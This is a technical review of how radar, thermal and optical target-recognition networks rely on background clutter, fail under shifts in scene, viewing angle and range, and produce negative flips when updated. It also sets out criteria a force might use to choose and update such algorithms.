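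The percentages for the vehicle and the background do not add up to 100 because either one is enough to identify most MSTAR vehicles. Nobody has fully explained where the background information comes from. Li and colleagues trace part of it to the contrast between vehicle and clutter, which follows similar curves in the training and test images. The collection records might settle the question, but they are not public.

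ATRNet-STAR needed another check because its vehicles are not centred in the image. The blank square moves with the vehicle, so its position might indicate the vehicle's type. Shaya therefore trained a network on only a black-and-white map of the blank and visible pixels, with no radar data. This mask-position control reached 5.2%, about twice the rate of guessing. The vehicle's position gives a little information about its type, but far too little to explain 63.3%.

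The control does not rule out traces of the vehicle that lie outside the square. Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, and Belloni and colleagues note that these echoes can carry information about the vehicle's structure into the surrounding clutter. Shadows are a more obvious trace. On flat ground, at a viewing angle of 15°, a truck three metres high casts a shadow of

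3 ÷ tan 15° ≈ 11 metres.

At ATRNet-STAR's resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres, an 80-pixel square is roughly 10 to 12 metres wide, so it extends only five or six metres from the vehicle's centre. The end of a long shadow would remain visible outside the square and indicate the vehicle's height. Shaya did not test shadow and terrain separately, so "vehicle removed" accurately describes the vehicle's own pixels but perhaps not all its effects on the image.

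### Moving the vehicles to a new scene

If the shadow's end were the main clue, it should still help somewhat to identify the vehicle on different ground. The official scene change can test this. Shaya trained networks on the vehicles on sandstone and bare soil and tested them in the city, the factory and the woodland.

| Input | Images held out from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
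| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Without the vehicle, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 6.9% in the new scenes, hardly more than the position of the square provides. The network had therefore learned background features that were almost entirely specific to the original scenes. This suggests that it relied more on terrain than on shadow, although the comparison is imperfect because trees and buildings also obscure shadows in the new scenes.

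The background had also become harmful in the new scenes. A network that received only the vehicle scored 30.8%, eight points more than one that received the whole image. It scored higher in all three places, with 32.5% against 23.9% at the factory, 30.2% against 22.2% in the city and 23.9% against 20.0% in the woodland. Liu and colleagues had suspected background interference when their own ten networks, including one pretrained on radar images, scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on this test. Shaya measured the interference directly by comparing networks with and without the background.

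Eight points is a small part of the loss, however. Between the old scenes and the new, accuracy fell by 74 points with whole images and by 64 with "vehicle only" images. One reason the second drop was still so large is that about two-thirds of each "vehicle only" image was typically ground, which the network could still learn from. The median box that annotators drew around a vehicle covers 2,025 pixels (45 by 45), while the visible square contains 6,400.

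Changing the scene also changes the vehicle's own image. A building or roadside tree may cast a radar shadow over the vehicle and weaken its echo. Radar also positions objects by how long their echoes take to return, so the top of a nearby tree can appear on top of the vehicle if both echoes arrive together, an effect called layover. The training set is also narrow, with 29 of the 40 types appearing only on sandstone. The scene-change result therefore reflects both a spurious pattern and a real change in the target's image, and removing the background addresses only the first.

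The 22.8% figure is not the accuracy of a fielded system. Liu and colleagues' crews parked civilian vehicles at set distances from one another, and nobody tried to hide them. A military developer may have secret data from many more places and can combine radar with other sensors. But Shaya also had help that a force in the field would lack, because his squares follow boxes that annotators placed using optical pictures and records of where each vehicle stood. In use, software would first have to find the vehicle and separate it from the ground. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) warns that this kind of pre-processing can lose details of the target and is difficult when the target does not cooperate. The results are better evidence about benchmarks than about weapons. They show that an algorithm can score above 90% on a standard test and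 still fail on most vehicles in another town.

### Looking from a different height

A change of viewing angle is a distribution shift that may involve no spurious pattern. A vehicle's echoes change with the angle, so a network that relies entirely on the vehicle can still fail to recognise it from a new angle. A force that builds a reference library therefore needs to know how many angles to cover.

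This was hard to tell from earlier comparisons, because adding an angle usually meant adding images. Shaya kept the total at 230 images per vehicle type, including those for validation, and divided them equally among the chosen angles, so a network trained at two angles received 115 from each. He trained networks on all 14 possible selections of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. The accuracies below are for networks trained at a single angle. Where the training and test angles are the same, the figure comes from images held out during training.

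| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88.0% | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | 87.8% | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | 89.2% | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | 82.8% |

The gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle best predicted accuracy. Shaya's averages are 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, but individual results vary widely around them. A 15° gap lowers accuracy relatively little between 30° and 45°, where accuracy stays above 70%, but no selection of angles gave more than 41.6% at 60°. Spacing sets of images evenly, such as every 15°, would therefore leave a library weaker at steep angles than in the middle of the range.

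Adding training angles did not improve accuracy unless it brought the nearest one closer to the test angle. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Training on both sides of the test angle also made little difference. For tests at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, and training at both 30° and 60° gave 71.3%. Adding 15° instead of 60° reduced accuracy to 63.9%, because half of the images came from an angle of little use. A force that can collect only a few hundred images per vehicle would do better to take them close to the angles from which it will operate.

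Shaya did not test whether the same holds with plentiful data, but Liu and colleagues' results give a hint. They trained a network of the same family at 15° only, with two to three times as many images. It scored 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. Compared with the top row of the table, that is about nine points higher at 30°, four points higher at 45° and no higher at 60°. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training recipes, but it suggests that more images at one angle do not make up for a large difference between the training and test angles.

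Direction matters at least as much as height. When Liu and colleagues trained ten networks on vehicles seen from one sixth of the compass and tested them on the rest, the networks scored between 14.9% and 29.0%. The background also changes with the angle, and none of these experiments blanked it, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from the vehicle. In use, the radar's angle is normally known, unlike the presence of a spurious pattern, so software can compare it with the reference library and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Shaya recommends checking this separately for each vehicle type, because a library with gaps for only some types causes its own errors.

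Optical systems have a similar problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested general-purpose detectors on military targets before and after further training on VisDrone, a set of drone images. The extra training modestly improved detection from the air but harmed detection from the ground.

### Thermal and ordinary cameras

Accuracy falls just as steeply with thermal cameras, which record heat instead of radar echoes. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the US Army's thermal videos of vehicles in a desert. The detectors had to find and name four vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a pickup truck and a sports utility vehicle, at distances from 1 to 2.5 kilometres. The researchers scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, names them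 correctly and raises fewer false alarms. At the trained distances, a standard small detector scored 99.4% and their modified version 99.6%. At 3 kilometres the scores were 26.3% and 37.7%.

A vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only a sixth shorter than at 2.5, so the size of the fall in score needs explaining. The near-perfect starting score may be part of the explanation. The dataset has one minute-long video of each vehicle at each distance, by day and by night, so the test frames at a trained distance come from the same videos as the training frames. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the high score is weak evidence of recognition, for much the same reason as on MSTAR.

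Safdar and colleagues also point to the smaller target, the loss of detail and the change in clutter. All three changed together, and the experiment did not use masking to separate their effects. Size is a plausible cause. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of finding drones in the sky, performance fell sharply once a drone covered less than one cell of the network's finest grid. Background also mattered, with detection worst against urban scenes and buildings. Some of the false alarms in front of buildings were aircraft that the detector mistook for drones. In the desert videos, the modified detector scored 62.2% on the tank at the new distance of 3 kilometres but only 16.3% on the civilian pickup, which is smaller and gives off less heat.

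Ordinary photographs allow a cleaner test of background, because an experimenter can cut out an object and paste it somewhere else. The Waterbirds images are made this way. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained networks on them with and without the 240 pictures, 5% of the training set of 4,795, that show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. Standard training gave 74.9% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background when those pictures were included, and 33.4% when they were left out.

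Some remedies depend even more on those few pictures. One method retrains only the last layer of the network, on images balanced across the combinations. It raised the worst score to 90.7% when exceptions were available. Without them, the worst score was 15.1%, less than half the result of standard training. A developer whose data show each vehicle type on only one kind of ground would have no exceptions to use.

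Roder and Schweighofer's method creates the missing exceptions. They mark the birds in 287 images and train a second network to separate bird from background in the rest. Another program fills the hole that each bird leaves, and they then paste birds onto backgrounds at random to make training images. With no real exceptions in the training data, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background reached about 92%. Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds as a possible next step for radar, but has not tried it. This would be harder with radar images because a vehicle's shadow and some of its echoes depend on the ground around it. A pasted vehicle with the wrong shadow could teach the network a new spurious pattern.

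## Experiments that compare base algorithms

Finding a base algorithm that ignores the background would be cheaper than collecting or faking images that break the link between background and vehicle. Test accuracy doesn't show whether an algorithm ignores the background, so Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the image contributed to the scores of eight networks trained on MSTAR.

### Dividing a score among vehicle, shadow and clutter

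Their measure was the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are three regions of a radar image: the target, its shadow and the clutter. The winnings are the raw score that the network gives to the correct vehicle type. The researchers recorded this score for all eight combinations of visible and hidden regions, filling the hidden ones with faint random noise. What a region adds depends on what is already visible, so the Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the three regions could appear. For clutter (C), with target (T), shadow (S) and score v, the average is

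φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(TC) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(SC) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(TSC) − v(TS)].

Suppose the score is 0 with everything hidden, 6 for the target alone, and 3 for the shadow or the clutter alone. Target and shadow together score 9, target and clutter 12, shadow and clutter 6, and the whole image 15. Clutter's Shapley value is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5, or 30% of the total. The target's is 7.5 and the shadow's is 3. Target and clutter score three points more together than separately, and the Shapley value splits this bonus equally between them. Hiding one region at a time would count the bonus twice, since the losses would be 9 for the target, 6 for the clutter and 3 for the shadow, which add up to 18 rather than 15.

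| Network | Parameters (millions) | Test accuracy | Clutter's share | Clutter's share, contrast evened out | Test accuracy, contrast evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 95.7% | 35.9% | 6.6% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 97.2% | 27.1% | 11.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 92.8% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 93.1% | 33.3% | 23.9% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 95.8% | 34.2% | 22.5% | 90.8% |
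| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 95.8% | 39.4% | 36.9% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 98.2% | 49.7% | 45.3% | 95.2% |

A developer who chose by test accuracy would pick ConvNeXt-Tiny, but half of its score came from clutter. AM-CNN was only one point less accurate, and just over a quarter of its score came from clutter. The two EfficientNets were the least accurate, yet almost a third of their scores came from clutter, so choosing an inaccurate network would not help either.

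Averages also hide differences between vehicle types. For the four types that stand out least from the ground, the target region's contribution in A-ConvNet was negative, meaning that the vehicle's own pixels lowered the score for the correct answer. In seven of the eight networks, target and clutter gave the largest bonus of any pair of regions, possibly because those networks used the contrast between the two.

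### Changing the contrast

The last two columns of the table come from a test of that explanation. Li and colleagues define the signal-to-clutter ratio, in decibels, as

20 log₁₀(mean brightness of target ÷ mean brightness of clutter).

In the training images, the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness averages 9.3 decibels for the BTR-70 and 16.7 for the ZSU-23-4, which makes them about 2.9 and 6.9 times as bright as their surroundings. To reduce this difference, the researchers chose a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels for each image and multiplied all the clutter pixels by the factor needed to reach it. For example, changing an image from 16.7 decibels to 12 required making the clutter 1.7 times as bright. The texture of the clutter stayed the same.

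Clutter's share fell to 6.6% in A-ConvNet, which suggests that this small network had mostly used contrast. In ConvNeXt-Tiny it fell only from 49.7% to 45.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that networks with many parameters can also memorise the clutter's texture. Besides size, the networks differed in design, and the largest ones started from weights pretrained on photographs. Pretraining is unlikely to explain ConvNeXt-Tiny's result, however, because it reduced that network's reliance on clutter.

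Every network became less accurate because changing the contrast made the training and test images less alike. ConvNeXt-Tiny lost the least, at three points, and EfficientNet-B0 lost fifteen. A buyer who treated this as a test of robustness would choose ConvNeXt-Tiny again, even though almost half its score still came from the ground. Changing the contrast did not disturb the texture it used.

In a harder test, *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* replaced the clutter around each vehicle with real clutter from elsewhere. Six networks that had scored between 96.1% and 98.4% on the original images lost 48 to 73 percentage points. ResNet18, which had been the most accurate, fell to 41.7%, while A-ConvNet, which started half a point lower, fell to 50.3%. Clutter shares, calculated from Shapley values, predicted the losses better than original accuracy did. The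 three networks with the lowest shares lost the least, although MobileNetV2, which had the highest share, lost less than two others. Shares are comparable only within one study. A-ConvNet's is 24% here and 36% in Li and colleagues' results, partly because the two teams divided up different scores.

An attention mechanism lets a network give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna, 2024) reports that adding one raises accuracy and robustness on MSTAR. The results for AM-CNN, which has an attention mechanism, only partly support this. Its clutter share is low, but it lost 48.9 points when the clutter changed, slightly more than A-ConvNet, which has no attention mechanism.

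### Pretraining on radar images

A radar foundation model seems a natural alternative to a network pretrained on photographs. The best-tested one is SARATR-X, whose developers hid patches of about 180,000 radar images and trained the network to reconstruct them, which requires no labels. *SARATR-X* (2024) reports competitive detection results on several radar datasets. It also reports that the network tended to overfit during long pretraining, and that the noise and low resolution of radar images made this worse.

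Liu and colleagues tested SARATR-X alongside HiViT, a network of the same design without the radar pretraining. On ATRNet-STAR's standard test, HiViT scored 86.8% and SARATR-X 96.4%. With 50 vehicle types and only 18,071 training images, the scores were 68.0% and 85.2%. In new scenes, they were 15.8% and 19.5%. Radar pretraining therefore improved a weak base algorithm considerably, but helped little in new scenes.

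Shaya compared SARATR-X with ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, using the masking design already described.

| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard | Whole image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, standard | Vehicle removed | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | Whole image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard | Vehicle removed | 67.5% | 63.3% |
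| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Whole image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | Vehicle only | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The two networks are about equally accurate on whole images in the standard tests. On images with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate in all three training runs. It can evidently extract more information from the ground, though it may not use that information when the vehicle is visible. Shaya suggests that reconstructing radar images teaches a network to represent terrain and clutter texture well, but has not tested this.

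Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, tested several methods of dividing ATRNet-STAR images into target and background without training on outlines. They scored the divisions with an index that is near zero for a random division and 100% for a perfect one. One method scored 0.5% with features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on photographs, and 23.0% with features from SARATR-X. Another rose from 11.8% to 36.9% with the same change of features. These results and the previous finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict at first, because features that distinguish ground from vehicle still describe the ground, and a classifier trained on them can use either.

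After the change of scene, ConvNeXt scores six percentage points higher than SARATR-X in Shaya's results, but three points lower in Liu and colleagues' results (16.5% against 19.5%). The two teams prepared the images and adapted the networks differently. In the woodland, ConvNeXt scored 20.0% in Shaya's test and 4.2% in Liu and colleagues' test. We can't tell from these results which network handles new scenes better, and both networks do poorly.

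Models that link images to language have less evidence behind them. Shaya tried CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with captions, and SARCLIP, a radar version. He left their weights unchanged and found that their features performed well below fully retrained networks on MSTAR. He describes these tests as early and gives no figures, and the tests do not rule out better results after retraining.

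### The best network depends on what changes

Liu and colleagues' rankings differ between conditions as well. Five of their ten networks illustrate this:

| Network | Standard test | New scenes | New viewing heights | New directions | New radar band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARATR-X | 96.4% | 19.5% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 96.0% | 16.5% | 43.1% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| HDANet | 89.1% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 79.5% |
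| LDSF | 88.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 60.9% |
| ViT | 76.4% | 12.9% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 65.7% |

HDANet performs best in new scenes, ConvNeXt at new heights, and ViT when targets are viewed from new directions. HDANet learns to outline the target as well as classify it, which may explain its advantage against unfamiliar backgrounds. LDSF also uses the phase of the radar wave, which ordinary brightness images omit. This seems to help it separate vehicles from clutter, but phase is sensitive to the viewing angle and the radar band, and LDSF performs poorly when either changes.

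Detector rankings can change greatly between a standard test and new scenes. Of six detectors, SARATR-X had the highest mean average precision on the standard test (95.5%) but the lowest in new scenes (20.4%). DiffDet4SAR scored 90.9% on the standard test and had the highest score in new scenes, at 37.2%.

### Methods that suppress the background

Developers can also keep their preferred network and change how they train it or prepare its images. The most direct method is segmentation, in which software outlines the vehicle and deletes everything else. With accurate outlines, a ResNet18 in the feature-alignment study scored 97.3% on MSTAR, and its score did not fall when the clutter changed. Those outlines came from three-dimensional models of each vehicle, so a user would have to know the vehicle's type before identifying it. When an algorithm drew the outlines from the image, the network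 scored 95.2% on the original images, but its score fell by 41 points with new clutter.

Poor segmentation can reduce accuracy more than the clutter it is meant to remove. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested it on real ones. It identified 93.8% of the vehicles from whole images, but 70.1% after segmentation. With unfamiliar clutter behind the vehicles, the figures were 87.7% and 58.8%. Segmentation settings that suited the simulated images could delete the whole target from a real image with low contrast, and later stages of the network cannot recover what has been deleted.

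Background swapping needs outlines only during training. For every training image, the developer makes a copy that keeps the vehicle and shadow but has different clutter, and trains the network to classify both. Contrastive feature alignment, a form of invariance training, adds a penalty when the network computes different internal features from the two versions:

total loss = average classification loss on both images + λ × weighted difference between their features.

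The weights are larger for features that change more when the clutter changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the feature-alignment study, the replacement clutter was either blank or artificial noise, and the researchers tested each network on real clutter that was not in its training data. Each cell below gives the result of standard training, followed by the result of alignment.

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Points lost with new clutter | Points lost with stronger clutter |
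|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9%, 98.0% | 47.6, 0.9 | 50.8, 4.8 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7%, 97.6% | 48.9, 0.5 | 34.6, 3.4 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0%, 96.5% | 69.7, −0.1 | 72.7, 2.1 |
| ResNet18 | 98.4%, 97.1% | 56.7, 1.1 | 51.0, 17.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1%, 95.5% | 72.7, 4.8 | 68.4, 19.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0%, 97.8% | 64.8, 3.7 | 54.4, 21.5 |

Alignment lowered scores on the original images by at most 1.3 points and removed almost all of the drop caused by new clutter. Swapping the clutter probably accounts for most of this, because ResNet18 did only about four points worse without the penalty. The choice of replacement clutter matters more than the penalty. Mixing blank and noisy backgrounds beat using just one kind by 2 points in one case and by 37 in the other.

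The last column shows that three of the aligned networks still lost between 17 and 22 points when the researchers made the clutter 3 decibels stronger, or about 1.4 times as bright. Those three are general image networks, while the three that lost less than five points were designed for radar. The choice of network therefore still mattered after the training had removed most of the reliance on clutter.

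A method that works for one shift may not work for another. When Jang and colleagues trained on simulated images and tested on real ones, feature alignment scored 86.2%, while an ordinary ResNet18 scored 91.3% and an ordinary ResNet50 scored 93.8%. Their own method, IRASNet, scored 96.7%. It uses outlines to learn which of its internal features belong to the target and shadow, and weakens the rest. It also trains a second network to tell the original simulated images from altered copies, while the first network learns features that make this difficult. An independent team should repeat the comparison, because Jang and colleagues developed one of the methods they tested.

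Causal regularisation has the weakest support as a remedy for background bias. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, a second network learns to weight each internal feature, which is meant to strengthen those that describe the target. Accuracy on the standard MSTAR test rose by between 0.9 and 5.8 points in four networks. It also rose from 96.4% to 98.4% at a steeper viewing angle and from 90.9% to 94.0% on new variants of the T-72. None of these tests changed the background independently of the vehicle. The background helps on the standard test, so a network that stopped using it would be more likely to lose a little accuracy than to gain any, and most of the aligned networks did lose a little. The gains may come from the extra capacity of the second network, which is a full-sized VGG16.

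### Criteria for choosing

A force can use accuracy on a standard test to rule out algorithms that are too weak, such as the ViT that scored 76.4%, but should not use it to rank those that pass. It also has to run all the candidates on the same tests, because published scores often come from different ones. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard MSTAR test and more than 33 of the harder ones, and studies also differ in how much background they leave in the images.

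The force should give the most weight to accuracy under shifted conditions, with a separate figure for each condition it expects. Suppose it must choose between SARATR-X and HDANet and is concerned only about a change of scene. On Liu and colleagues' figures, SARATR-X is 7.3 points more accurate in familiar scenes and HDANet is 14.1 points more accurate in new ones. HDANet is the better choice if new scenes make up more than 7.3 ÷ (7.3 + 14.1), or about 34%, of the images. At that share, both would still mislabel three vehicles in ten, so the force might reasonably reject both.

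Background-only accuracy shows whether a good score could have come from the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya recommends reporting it together with accuracy on the vehicle alone, which takes two extra training runs per test. High background-only accuracy is a warning about the data as well as the algorithm. The tester can check how much the finished network uses the background by replacing the clutter in the test images or calculating Shapley values.

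Calibration and the ability to abstain matter because none of these algorithms is reliable in new conditions. Suppose two algorithms each label 80 of 100 images correctly, and the force sends each algorithm's 20 least confident answers to an analyst. If those answers include 15 of the first algorithm's 20 errors, 75 of its remaining 80 labels are correct, or 94%. If the second algorithm's confidence is unrelated to its errors, its accuracy on the remaining images stays at about 80%. Li, Liu and Shaya's comparisons do not measure accuracy after the least confident answers are removed, so they do not show which network would be better at referring its errors.

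Another of Shaya's experiments shows why a force should look at more than average accuracy. He trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, it identified 68.6% of the first group and 9.0% of the second. Accuracy at 60° was 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle, so adding those images for most types made the other ten harder to identify. The network assigned 89.5% of the 60° images of those ten types to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. Average accuracy over all 40 types still rose to about 54%. A force that looked only at the average would see a large improvement and might never notice that the network almost always misidentified ten types.

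The last criterion is variation between training runs, which may not show on the standard test because of underspecification. For whole images, the standard deviation over Shaya's three runs of ConvNeXt was 0.1 points on the standard tests and 0.8 in new scenes. A two-point difference in new scenes between single runs of two algorithms could therefore be due to chance. The training recipe can matter far more than the random seed, as the two woodland scores for ConvNeXt show. Another team's score for a network of the same name may not apply, so a developer should submit the exact recipe it intends to use, with results from several runs.

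## Experiments on updating an algorithm

Once a system is in the field, its current model becomes a candidate too. A force considering an update has to compare the new version with the one its units already use, and a rise in average accuracy looks like a good reason to accept it. But a model can become more accurate overall and still fail on images that its predecessor identified correctly. Suppose a tester runs both versions on the same 10,000 images:

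| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but the new model gets 400 images wrong that the old one got right. Each of these is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. This rate can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures, which would be the same if the new model had corrected 200 of the old model's errors and added none, or corrected 1,000 and added 800. To find the flips, the tester has to save both models' answers and compare them image by image.

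With 600 gains and 400 losses, the update is harmful overall if the average loss is more than 1.5 times as bad as the average gain is good. That could easily be the case if most of the gains are in telling one type of lorry from another, while the losses include buses that the new model labels as troop carriers.

A standard check for forgetting would miss the problem. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) shows that forgetting equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. Here that is 4% − 6% = −2%, which looks like an improvement. Another measure is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, here 8,600 ÷ 9,000, or 95.6%. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) attributes this measure to Bansal and colleagues, who pointed out that a change in a model's behaviour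 can make the people who work with it less productive. For example, an operator who has learned to trust the system on one type of vehicle gets no warning that an update has made it unreliable for that type.

### How common negative flips are

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) described and measured negative flips in image classification. It compared two copies of a large network, ResNet-152, that differed only in their starting weights. Each identified 78.3% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the photographs, which is another example of underspecification. If gains and losses were equally common, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the identifications from right to wrong and leave accuracy unchanged.

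The researchers then measured the effect of several kinds of update, with and without two remedies.

| Change from old model to new | Negative flip rate, no remedy | With focal distillation | With ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 6.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 4.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Twice as many images per class | 4.0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
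| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 8.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The larger network cut the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%, but almost 5% of the identifications still changed from right to wrong. Two models that started from the same pretrained weights still had a negative flip rate of 7.8% on photographs of plant and animal species. Flips also occurred when the new model's training started from the old model's weights, so a developer who only trains an existing model further cannot assume that it will keep getting the same cases right.

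These rates come from everyday photographs, on which the networks made many more errors than they do on MSTAR, so the rates don't apply directly to radar images. To compare rates across tasks, Yan and colleagues divide each rate by the one expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the 10,000-image example, the old model is right on 90% of images and the new one is wrong on 8%, so the expected rate is 7.2%. The actual rate of 4% is 56% of that. For the retrained ResNet-18 in the first row of the table, the ratio was 30%.

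A tester would like to know in advance which images will flip. Yan and colleagues found that flips were more common among images with uncertain classifications, but uncertainty did not clearly separate the images that flipped from the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easily computed warning signs in language models, including low confidence and large changes in output between versions, and found none that worked in every setting. The tester therefore needs correct labels, at least for the images on which the two versions disagree.

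### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping the old model avoids every negative flip but also gives up every gain. Focal distillation, Yan and colleagues' own remedy, trains the new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. It adds a penalty for differences between the two models' raw scores:

total loss = classification loss + λ × sum over images of w × ½‖z(new) − z(old)‖².

The weight w is α for images that the old model got wrong and α + β for those it got right. With α = 1 and β = 5, a difference counts six times as much on images the old model got right. When the researchers retrained ResNet-18, equal weights on all images lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 3.9%, and the focal version lowered it to 2.4%. The error rate rose by 0.2 percentage points. Giving more weight to the images that the old model got right, without copying its scores, helped little here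 and raised the negative flip rate on the species photographs from 7.8% to 11.1%.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, which cancels some of their individual quirks. When the old and new versions each used 16 networks, the rate fell to 1.7%, but the system had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. A drone with little spare memory may be unable to run it. *RAGFlip* (2026) credits Schumann and colleagues with another remedy, weight interpolation, in which the developer sets the weights between their old and new values. This adds no computation when the system is in use.

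*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another line of research, on methods that keep the old model's predictions and, for each input, choose between them and the new model's or combine the two. A force could also keep both models and send the images they disagree on to an analyst. In the example, the two versions would disagree on between 1,000 and 1,400 images, depending on how often they make the same mistake when both are wrong. At least 95.6% of the labels they agree on would be right. The force would have to run two models and find time for an analyst to look at more than one image in ten.

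All of these methods are designed to preserve the old model's correct answers, which may not be worth preserving. In the earlier example, 95% of each vehicle type stood on its usual ground. Replacing the classifier that follows terrain with the one that uses only shape would introduce errors on about 143 of 1,000 test images and correct errors on about 43. A negative flip rate of 14% would then count against an update that the force ought to want. Distillation could also pass the reliance on terrain to the new model, because it rewards matching the old scores most strongly on images where terrain gave the right answer. A tester can avoid the misleading result by counting flips on images in which each type stands equally often on grass and sand. On those images, the same update introduces errors on 7.5% and corrects errors on 42.5%.

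### Filling only part of a reference library

An update can also make an algorithm worse at identifying vehicles whose own training images have not changed. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Shaya gave only 30 of 40 vehicle types training images at the test angle. The other ten types had the same number of images, at the same angle, as in the networks trained without any images at the test angle, so the difference in their accuracy came from the other types' images. He ran four rounds with a different group of ten each time, so every type went without test-angle images once. Besides the 45-degree gap already described, he tested two smaller ones.

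| Training angle and test angle | No type has images at the test angle | The ten types without them, when the other 30 have them | The 30 types with them | Images of the ten given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

The partial library did more damage at the larger gaps. If an update lowered accuracy on the ten types from 22.4% to 9.0%, at least 60% of the old model's correct answers on them would become negative flips. The network labeled 89.5% of the images of these types as one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. These mistakes made up 98% of its errors on the ten types.

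Shaya attributes this to the network using the viewing angle as a clue to the type. In training, every image taken at 60° showed one of the 30 types, so the new images made a steep view spurious evidence for those types and against the other ten. He did not test this explanation separately, and he trained each network from scratch instead of updating an existing one. The size of the effect depended heavily on which types were missing. In individual runs at the largest gap, accuracy on the missing types ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%. At a gap of 15 degrees, the average loss was only about two points.

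A force could easily fill a library in this uneven way. Suppose its drones begin flying higher and collect many images of enemy armour from steep angles, and the developer adds these to the training set without adding similar images of civilian lorries. Shaya's result suggests that the new model would tend to label lorries seen from above as armoured vehicles, even if the old model had sometimes recognised them. He used no military vehicles, so the size of this risk is unknown, but the mechanism does not depend on whether the vehicles are military or civilian.

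Checking the library only for the type that the software names will not catch the mistake, because that type does have images at the new angle. The software also has to look for gaps in types that it ranked low, as Shaya's type-by-type check would. Alternatively, the force can leave the new views out of training until every type has some. If it cannot wait, it should test the types without new views separately at the new angle.

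### Adding new types

Negative flips become more common when an update adds classes. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then a new one on all 1,000. On test images from the original 500 classes, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of the images were negative flips. When the new model was a ResNet-50, the error rate on those classes fell to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images were still negative flips.

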